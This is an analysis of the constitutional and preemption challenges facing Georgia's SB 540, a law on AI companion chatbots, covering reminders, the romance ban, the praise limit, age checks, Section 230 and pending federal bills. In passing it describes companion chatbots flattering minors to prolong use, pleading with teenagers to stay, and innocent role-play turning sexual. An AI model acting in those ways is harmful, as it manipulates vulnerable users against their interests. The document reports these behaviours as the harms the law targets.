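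Companies have had some success challenging social media warnings. A federal court blocked Colorado's warning label for minors in 2025, and the state has appealed. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, relies on that ruling in its lawsuit against a Minnesota warning law. In its complaint (NetChoice, 2026), the group also quotes the Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a case about what a Colorado therapist may say to minors, for the principle that no official may "command our tongues or silence our voices". On November 13, 2026, the group sued New York over another social media warning. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) described that warning as forcing websites to act as the state's mouthpieces.

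Georgia's reminder differs from these warnings in two ways. It states an undisputed fact, that the user is talking to a chatbot, while social media warnings concern a product's effects on its users. NetChoice calls those effects a matter of scholarly debate in the Minnesota case, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). SB 540 also lets the operator choose the words instead of requiring a script written by the state.

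A company's best argument is that the reminder is unnecessary. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court required the state to show that a mandatory disclosure addressed a harm "potentially real not purely hypothetical". In the British experiment with labels, nearly everyone who saw no label still knew they had talked with an AI. A company could also cite the researchers who think reminders may make isolated people feel worse. And it could dispute whether the lenient test applies, because the Supreme Court developed it for advertising, and a notice in the middle of a private conversation isn't an advertisement.

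The notice at the start of each session will probably survive, as will the hourly notices for minors, since young children are more easily confused. The notice every three hours for adults is somewhat less likely to survive because there is little evidence that it achieves anything, though it places only a small burden on operators.

### The ban on romantic role-play

SB 540 restricts both sexual conversations with minors and innocent romance, and the two have very different prospects in court.

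States can restrict sexual material for children more than almost any other speech. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court let New York punish people for selling minors sexual magazines that adults could legally buy. Companies are also unlikely to want a test case about sexual role-play with a 13-year-old.

Innocent romance is closer to the speech in *Brown*, in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a state has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed" (quoted in MediaPost's *NetChoice Seeks To Strike Down Nebraska Parental Consent*). California's studies showed only a correlation between games and aggression, and its law did not restrict other violent entertainment.

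A challenger could make similar points about SB 540. Evidence on whether companions make minors lonelier is weak, and most of the longer studies involve adults. Because the law exempts entertainment, a character in a dating game may be able to flirt with a 13-year-old, while a companion app is barred from playing a 17-year-old's boyfriend. The ban applies even when parents approve. SB 540 also requires operators to offer a tool that turns off relationship features, which looks like a less restrictive alternative to the ban. A company could argue that if the tool works, families who object to romance can use it, and the state needn't ban romance for other minors.

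Georgia would answer that the law restricts a kind of relationship rather than an idea. A novel or a game tells much the same love story to everyone, whereas a companion remembers one child's insecurities and adapts to them for months. The tool is a poor substitute for the ban, since the operator may give it only to the minor. The state could also cite ParentsTogether Action's tests of Character.AI to argue that innocent role-play often turns sexual.

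The rules on sexual content will probably survive. The ban on nonsexual romance could be upheld or struck down, and Georgia has a stronger case for applying it to a 12-year-old than to a 17-year-old.

### The limit on "excessive praise"

Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from giving minors "excessive praise designed to deepen emotional attachment or prolong use." This rule raises a constitutional problem because it restricts speech based on its content, limiting how a chatbot may praise a teenager's essay but not how it may criticise it. It may also be unconstitutionally vague.

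A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits, or if it leaves officials free to enforce it however they like. Courts demand more precision when a law restricts speech, because people who are unsure what is prohibited tend to avoid legal speech too. An operator that can't tell when praise becomes excessive may make its chatbot less encouraging to every minor, including a 14-year-old who has just finished her first short story.

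A lawsuit in Arkansas raises a similar objection to Act 900's ban on social media practices that "evoke any addiction or compulsive behavior". According to the complaint, "What is 'addictive' to some minors may not be addictive to others" (Insurance Journal, 2025). NetChoice won an injunction in December 2025 against a related law on how online services display information, and later asked a court to block Act 900.

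Georgia's wording is better than Arkansas's. It covers only praise that the operator designed to deepen attachment or prolong use, and a company should know what it designed. The state can seek penalties only for knowing violations, and the Attorney General can publish examples of what counts. A written instruction such as "tell the user she is more special than anyone else when she tries to leave" would plainly break the rule.

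The state has less evidence on flattery than on the other manipulative techniques. The Harvard experiments on goodbyes didn't test praise, so they don't show that flattery keeps people talking. The flattery rule would probably fail if a court applied strict scrutiny. Families would lose little protection, since the rules on exclusive reliance and discouraging breaks would still cover the worst flattery.

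### Can Georgia require age checks?

The age check before explicit features is easier to defend in court because of *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). The Supreme Court there upheld a Texas law requiring age verification on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that the state may keep such material from children and that checking adults' ages burdens their rights only incidentally.

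Georgia's requirement is narrower than Texas's in that it applies to a feature rather than a whole website, but it may cover a wider range of material. The Texas law covered material that is obscene by the standards for minors, which excludes works of serious value to them. SB 540 borrows its definition of "sexually explicit conduct" from Georgia's criminal law on the sexual exploitation of children, which lists acts and makes no exception for works of serious value. An operator could argue that the requirement therefore covers some serious fiction, though this would probably matter in only a few cases.

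Lower courts have begun to approve age checks well beyond pornography. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' social media accounts. Masnick and Gellis's *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, sharply criticises the ruling, blaming it on a "moral panic" and warning that age verification is spreading from adult sites to everything else. Critics and supporters agree on the direction of the case law, which favours Georgia.

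### Is the law's coverage too vague?

In its letter asking for a veto, CCIA objected that the law's coverage depends partly on the phrase "harmful to minors", which the bill doesn't define. This misdescribes the law, because the phrase appears only once in the General Assembly's final text, in the exemption for chatbots connected with games, films, television and theme parks. A chatbot that discusses "material harmful to minors" loses that exemption, but the law covers it only if it also meets the three-part definition of a companion. The phrase has no effect on Replika or Maya.

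The wording matters to a film studio that wants to know whether its promotional chatbot is exempt. A court could help the studio by borrowing a meaning from the section of the Georgia code just before SB 540's. That section, in force since July 2025, requires age verification on websites where more than a third of the content is "material harmful to minors", according to Ungovr's *Georgia*.

CCIA's main precedent is *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided on March 12, 2026. The Ninth Circuit rejected part of California's law on designing online services for children because a ban on uses of data "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being gave companies no guidance about its scope. CCIA called the wording similar to Georgia's, but the resemblance is superficial. Georgia's phrase uses "material" as a noun meaning content, and it defines who is exempt. California's used "materially" to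 describe how serious a harm had to be, and it defined what companies were forbidden to do. *Bonta* is therefore a better precedent for challenging Georgia's "excessive praise" wording than for challenging the provision CCIA attacked.

Two of CCIA's other precedents come from Texas, and both are still on appeal. On October 28, 2026, the full Fifth Circuit agreed to rehear the appeals and vacated a panel's July opinion. None of these courts' decisions binds a judge in Georgia.

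CCIA criticised the phrase "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" as subjective but did not discuss it in its constitutional argument. It could have argued that the phrase is too vague, because it leaves real doubt about whether the law covers study buddies and wellness apps. But uncertainty about some products doesn't usually make a whole law void, and Replika's developer would struggle to claim it doesn't know that it sells a companion.

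### What Georgia's social media case suggests

NetChoice's challenge to another Georgia law is the best guide to how a lawsuit over SB 540 might go. That law, Senate Bill 351, passed in 2024 and requires social media platforms to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before anyone under 16 opens an account. NetChoice sued in May 2025, two months before the law was due to take effect.

On June 26, 2025, Judge Amy Totenberg blocked the social media provisions while the case continued. A state that restricts speech must have a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law (Capitol Beat, 2025), and Totenberg thought Georgia was unlikely to meet that standard. She found that the law restricted minors' rights and discouraged anonymous speech (Fortune, 2025). The *Brief for Amici Curiae State of Utah and 31 Other States* (Utah Attorney General's Office, 2025) supported Georgia's appeal.

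The Eleventh Circuit reversed Totenberg's decision on October 15, 2026. NetChoice had brought a *facial* challenge, which asks a court to block a law for everyone, not just one company, so it had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications were substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) quotes Judge Kevin Newsom's opinion, which found that NetChoice hadn't given the court enough information to make that comparison. NetChoice hadn't supplied a full list of the members that SB 351 covers.

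Georgia's win was narrower than it looks, because the court didn't hold that every part of SB 351 is constitutional. It also rejected the argument that "commercially reasonable" age verification is too vague, but only because Totenberg had raised it herself and NetChoice never had. SB 540 uses the same phrase for its own age checks, so a future challenger could still make that argument. The case has gone back to Totenberg, and NetChoice said in a news release that it was evaluating its next legal steps (Manins, 2026, *Georgia can limit minors’ social media accounts, judges say*).

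The ruling makes a facial challenge to SB 540 difficult. A challenger would have to describe the full range of products and conversations the law covers, and many of its applications are easy to defend, such as requiring measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child how to harm herself. An *as-applied* challenge, in which one operator contests one rule as it affects its own app, would need much less evidence. But a win would protect only that operator, and few companies want to be known for defending chatbots that flirt with teenagers.

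NetChoice is a plausible challenger. It has sued at least a dozen states over social media laws, by MediaPost's count. Its members include OpenAI and Meta, but each has a reason to hesitate. OpenAI would have to show that SB 540 threatens it by arguing that ChatGPT might be a companion chatbot, which the company normally denies. Meta has a better claim to be affected because of its AI Studio. If NetChoice follows the timetable of its last Georgia case, it will sue in the spring of 2027.

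Manins reports that the two sides also argued about cost, and they would probably do so again. Georgia told the court that platforms already have much of the necessary technology and that its price is falling. NetChoice replied that some of its members could not afford to comply. That argument would be more convincing for a small companion app company than for Meta.

Even a successful challenge might remove only a few rules. SB 540 has no clause preserving the rest of the law if a court strikes down one part, but Georgia's code has a general rule that does. The crisis protocol doesn't depend on the limit on praise, so a court could easily strike down one and keep the other. The account tools also look fairly safe from being struck down. In July 2026 a judge let Nebraska enforce a more intrusive rule requiring social platforms to give parents tools for monitoring minors' messages, and NetChoice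 appealed, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Wants Court To Block Nebraska Minor-Monitoring Law* (2026).

The General Assembly also added a clause stating that SB 540 does not authorise "content moderation practices inconsistent with" the state or federal constitution. The clause won't save an otherwise invalid rule, since no statute can authorise a violation of the Constitution anyway.

### Does Section 230 protect chatbot companies?

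Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, stops states from holding an online service liable as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why a family usually can't sue a social network over a stranger's post.

Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content provided by others, probably gives companion apps little protection from SB 540, because the app's own model generates the replies. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, when he said that AI can produce content that goes beyond selecting or organising other people's. A company could argue that its model learned from other people's writing and is responding to the user's words, but most human authors also learn from other people's writing and respond to what others say.

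Characters that users write are a harder case. If a user creates a character called Dr Ellis and writes "licensed psychologist" in the public description, Section 230 may protect the platform that displays the description, because the user provided the text. It is much less likely to cover what the model then generates as Dr Ellis.

Many of SB 540's duties don't concern publishing. The Eleventh Circuit held in the SB 351 case that Section 230 doesn't stop Georgia from limiting targeted advertising to minors, because the limit governs how platforms themselves act. The same reasoning should apply to SB 540's requirements for reminders, crisis protocols and account tools.

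### What can the president's order do?

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, cannot cancel SB 540, because only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can displace a state law. The order told the US attorney general to set up a task force for court challenges to state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered a problem. It also threatened to restrict federal broadband money and other grants to states with such laws.

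The White House said it wouldn't target state laws that protect children or consumers or prevent fraud, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). That assurance covers most of SB 540. The order's own exemption for child safety is narrower. It appears in the section on legislation the White House should recommend to Congress, not in the task force's instructions, so Georgia is relying partly on a statement the administration could withdraw. The reminders for adults have less protection than the rules for minors, though they are arguably a consumer measure.

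Georgia Republicans were still careful about the administration's position. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Senator Kay Kirkpatrick checked with the administration about a separate bill on AI in health insurance before the legislature passed it. When Kemp signed SB 540, the Georgia Senate said in a release that the law "aligns with that agenda", referring to the president's call for a national framework in which states still protect children online.

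By mid-June 2026 the White House had not indicated that it had sued a state or withheld money under the order, and states had introduced more AI bills than the year before. If the task force sues Georgia, it will need a legal argument, such as a conflict with an existing federal statute, because showing that SB 540 is burdensome wouldn't be enough to win.

### Would the bills in Congress displace SB 540?

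Georgia's legislators set the 2027 start date partly to give Congress time to act, and more than half of that time has passed. The proposals in Congress differ greatly in how much state law they would override.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Probable effect on SB 540 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, House discussion draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Little or none |
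| White House package, under negotiation in June 2026 | State regulation of AI, for three years | Could suspend most or all of it |
| Senate bill on the most advanced models, under negotiation in September 2026 | State AI laws, to an unknown extent | Depends on the text |
| GUARD Act, as introduced in October 2025 | At least those that conflict with it | Would make most rules for minors redundant |

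Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the House draft. It would not override state laws on the use or deployment of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 540 is a law on deployment because it regulates companies that make companion chatbots available to the public. Trahan's office listed several state laws that the draft would affect. They mainly cover training data, watermarks and catastrophic risks, and none is about companion chatbots.

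Some AI safety groups think the provision would reach further than its sponsors claim. A company that trains its own companion model could argue that SB 540 in effect regulates development, because the company can comply with the rules on romance or secrecy only by training the model differently. The word "specifically" makes that argument weak, because the company can also comply by using instructions and filters.

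The White House package is the most serious threat to SB 540. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), citing Axios, reported that the administration was offering senators a trade in which Congress would block state AI regulation for three years and pass three online safety measures: the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas of people, and a federal age-verification requirement. Senator Marsha Blackburn was leading work on the text. If Congress passed such a package in March 2027 without an exception for child safety, Georgia might be unable to enforce SB 540 until March 2030.

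That exchange would be bad for teenagers who use companion apps unless the federal measures included rules on secrecy, manipulation and crisis referrals. Age verification alone wouldn't stop an app from pleading with a 15-year-old to stay. The exchange would also contradict the administration's assurance about child safety laws, which gives Georgia's members of Congress a strong argument for an exception.

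The Senate bill would require developers of the most capable AI models to guard against catastrophic risks and would let the government block unsafe releases, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which relies on Reuters reporting. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks. The draft would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text by mid-September. If it overrides only state laws on catastrophic risk, it would not affect SB 540. A broader clause could displace Georgia's rules on companion chatbots without replacing them with similar ones.

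Josh Hawley, who had chaired the hearing where Megan Garcia testified, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and make chatbots disclose every 30 minutes that they aren't human. An operator could obey both this bill and Georgia's law by excluding minors and showing the more frequent notice. Georgia's crisis protocol would still apply to adults, and to any minor who got past the age check, unless the final federal text expressly overrode state laws. The constitutional objections to Georgia's rule on romance would be much stronger against the federal ban, since it would keep a 17-year-old from even a harmless platonic companion.

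The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its unfinished bills expire with it. Sponsors can reintroduce them, but a new Congress seldom passes a disputed technology law within six months. Congress therefore looks unlikely to override SB 540 before July 2027. It is more likely to do so afterwards, when companies will be complying with several state laws and will have more reason to want a single national one.

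### Georgia could change the law itself

Georgia's legislature meets again in January 2027 and usually finishes by early April, so it has time to amend SB 540 before July. Any bill it passes will go to a new governor. Keisha Lance Bottoms, a Democrat and former mayor of Atlanta, won the November election, according to *Georgia Democrats sweep statewide races as Keisha Lance Bottoms makes history* (Wynn, 2026). A governor can't suspend a statute, so Bottoms can affect the text only by proposing changes and signing or vetoing bills.

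SB 540 had support from both parties, so the change of governor doesn't obviously put it at risk. Amendments could make it easier to defend in court. A one-line amendment could define "material harmful to minors" by reference to the neighbouring section of the code, which would remove CCIA's stated objection. Legislators could also limit the ban on innocent romance to younger teenagers, or let parents of older ones waive it. They could replace "excessive praise" with a narrower rule against chatbots flattering minors who try to leave, which would be easier to understand and closer to the conduct that researchers have tested.

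If the legislature doesn't change the text, much will depend on Tanya Miller, the incoming Attorney General. Her office would defend SB 540 in court, and it could make a vagueness challenge harder to win by issuing guidance with clear examples. The guidance would be most useful before spring, the time of year when the last challenge to a Georgia law of this kind began.
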